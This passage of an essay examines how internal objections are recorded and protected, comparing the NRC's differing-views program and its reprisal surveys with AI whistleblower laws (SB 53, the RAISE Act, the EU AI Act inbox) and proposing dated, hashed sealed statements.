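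7. The agency keeps the file for 30 years, including the original objection, the panel's report and the decision. The employee can ask for its release, though management decides.

The directive requires the panel to ignore the employee's possible motives. That makes sense for a safety agency, since an engineer who objects out of spite can still be right about a technical fault. But the file would help anyone who later wanted to judge those motives, because it would record what the employee objected to, when, and what they proposed instead.

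The first step is the weak point because an engineer who persuades a manager informally may leave no record, so the most successful objections can be the hardest to prove. The form partly makes up for this by asking about earlier conversations, but only people whose conversations failed have to fill it in.

Staff seldom use the formal channels. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year, and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten formal objections a year or fewer. Low use could mean that informal talks work well or that people are afraid. Harrison's review for the agency, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), concluded that the number of filings does not indicate how well the channels work, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Managers Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the channels would be worth keeping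 even if they never changed a decision.

In March 2026 the agency cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 working days to between 11 and 21. It now ranks objections by importance for safety and frees reviewers from other work. A quick answer is more useful to someone who wants to stop a mistake, but it leaves less time to investigate. Nuclear News describes two trials, both of non-concurrences, which are too few to show whether the reviews have become worse.

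### Do people who object suffer for it?

Many of those who used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's channels for dissent thought it had hurt them at work. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75 percent of respondents to a 2013 survey about non-concurrences said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work, 25 percent thought they had missed promotions, and 25 percent reported verbal abuse. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

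These percentages may describe very few people. The first four would result if eight people had answered and 6, 5, 2 and 2 of them had said yes. The 32 percent can't come from eight people, so the number of answers may have varied by question. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) worked out from a leaked page that about nine people who had filed differing professional opinions answered a similar survey in 2013. In the 2016 survey, 100 percent reported some harm, but Lochbaum concedes that this could have been a single person.

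The NRC had blacked out those figures, and it refused Lochbaum's appeal. It said the group was so small, and so many of its members publicly known, that a result of "all" or "none" would reveal what particular people had said. This is a reasonable worry, but it means that when few people use a channel, the agency can't easily publish evidence that the channel is safe to use.

There is some evidence beyond the objectors' own word. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed several cases in which someone's performance rating fell in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that the objection was the cause. A larger 2015 survey covered the whole staff. In NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains the agency's study of reprisals, about 62 percent of employees said they would be willing to use the formal channels and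 about 15 percent said they would not. Of the unwilling, 82 percent gave fear of the consequences as a reason. So roughly one employee in eight would keep an objection out of the formal record because of fear, even though the agency had encouraged dissent for decades.

### What the law on AI would preserve

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a similar channel at AI companies. According to the text published by FindLaw, large developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may not punish those employees for taking such concerns to their managers, the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

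An employee can use this channel before any incident, so it could preserve a warning even if no incident follows. But unless the company is violating SB 53 itself, the law covers a warning only if the employee believes there is a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and that happens in one of a few listed ways, such as an AI escaping its developer's control. Seven people died on Challenger, so Boisjoly's warning could have met a similar threshold only through the property damage from losing the shuttle.

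Most objections inside an AI company are probably more modest, such as a request for two more weeks of testing. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in would have been protected only if they had reason to believe that a catastrophe was possible or that the company was breaking the law, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks also covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors, who often do safety testing.

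The section on whistleblowers doesn't require companies to keep the reports for any set period. But the quarterly updates should at least leave a version of each report in the directors' papers, where a court could later look for it.

Incident reports are much less useful for recording objections. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours, as the trade site The Paypers reported in November 2026. These reports give a dated account of what went wrong, but if nothing goes wrong, there is no report in which an employee's objection could appear.

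Illinois will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a US state. An auditor who asks for past objections could find some that were not followed by an incident, but only if the company kept them and the auditor treats them as relevant.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online inbox for reports about AI providers, which gives people a channel outside the companies. Contractors and shareholders can use it as well as employees (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people can send documents and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. Legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, so anyone who used the inbox before then took a bigger risk.

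A report to this inbox doesn't have to concern an incident, and the company can't delete the regulator's copy. But the inbox is for reports of harmful practices and breaches of the EU's AI Act, so a researcher who thinks a lawful release is unwise may have nothing to report.

The companies' own channels have a similar gap. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline in 2024. In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that same year, Anthropic promised to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously and to track and investigate the reports. That promise doesn't cover staff who think the policy itself permits too much. The NRC's procedure is broader in this respect, because it is for people who think an official position is wrong, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

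### Writing for the record

If filing an objection is easy and safe, people will also do it to protect themselves. An engineer who files a warning before every launch will eventually seem to have foreseen a failure. It therefore helps to keep all of a person's objections together, including those that proved wrong, and to ask for a definite prediction, since a vague warning fits almost any outcome.

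Retaliation has the opposite effect. Like OpenAI's old exit agreements, it makes the objections people do raise more credible and their silence less informative. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a given researcher had a serious concern about a release. The other numbers here are invented too:

| | Would file if seriously concerned | Would file anyway | Chance of a serious concern if they filed | Chance if they didn't |
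|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing is safe | 80 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 33% | 8% |
| Filing is risky | 30 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 71% | 15% |

An objection is much better evidence of real concern when filing it is risky, but 70 of every 100 seriously concerned people then say nothing. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 would discourage open disagreement. If so, silence at OpenAI may have become harder to interpret.

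Anonymity makes people less afraid to object, but it also makes it harder for them to prove later that an objection was theirs. The NRC compromises by letting a manager submit an objection for someone whose name only that manager knows. The manager can later confirm who wrote it. At an AI company, the safety team may be so small that an objection's author can't be hidden at all. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

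Confidentiality need not prevent researchers from recording objections. The NRC tells employees to cite documents in its filing system by number instead of attaching copies. An AI researcher could write, "On 3 March I asked the head of testing to delay the release, for the reasons in document 412." Outsiders would learn almost nothing from this sentence, but a court could ask for document 412.

That works only if document 412 still exists. Objections made only in a chat that automatically deletes messages are lost. A short dated note to a manager, in a system that keeps its messages, would preserve the objection without keeping the whole conversation.

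### Sealed statements

Researchers can also leave a sealed, dated statement with somebody outside the company. Scientists have done this for centuries to prove who discovered something first. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent a sealed envelope to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He died that June. The academy opened the envelope in 2000, and mathematicians found that he had anticipated important results that others published years after his death. It is hard to know whether AI researchers have left similar statements about safety, because a sealed statement stays secret until someone opens it.

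An AI researcher who gave a full statement to a notary might be breaking a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects disclosures to managers and certain authorities, but not to private custodians. The researcher can avoid most of this problem with a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns the statement into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string if the text is too long or too random to guess. The researcher gives only the string to the custodian, who records the date. Years later, anyone with the original file can run the program again and see whether the strings match. Someone has to keep the original file, because it can't be restored from the string.

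Sealing also creates a new way to cheat. A researcher could deposit one statement predicting disaster and another predicting all will go well, then reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the custodian would need to know who made each deposit and disclose how many that person had made.

Even an honest sealed statement proves only that someone held a view by a certain date. A researcher who seals a warning and tells nobody gives the company no chance to respond, whereas Boisjoly sent his memo to a vice president who could act on it. It would be better to send the objection to a named manager and then deposit its hash, so that the company receives the warning and can't later dispute what it contained.
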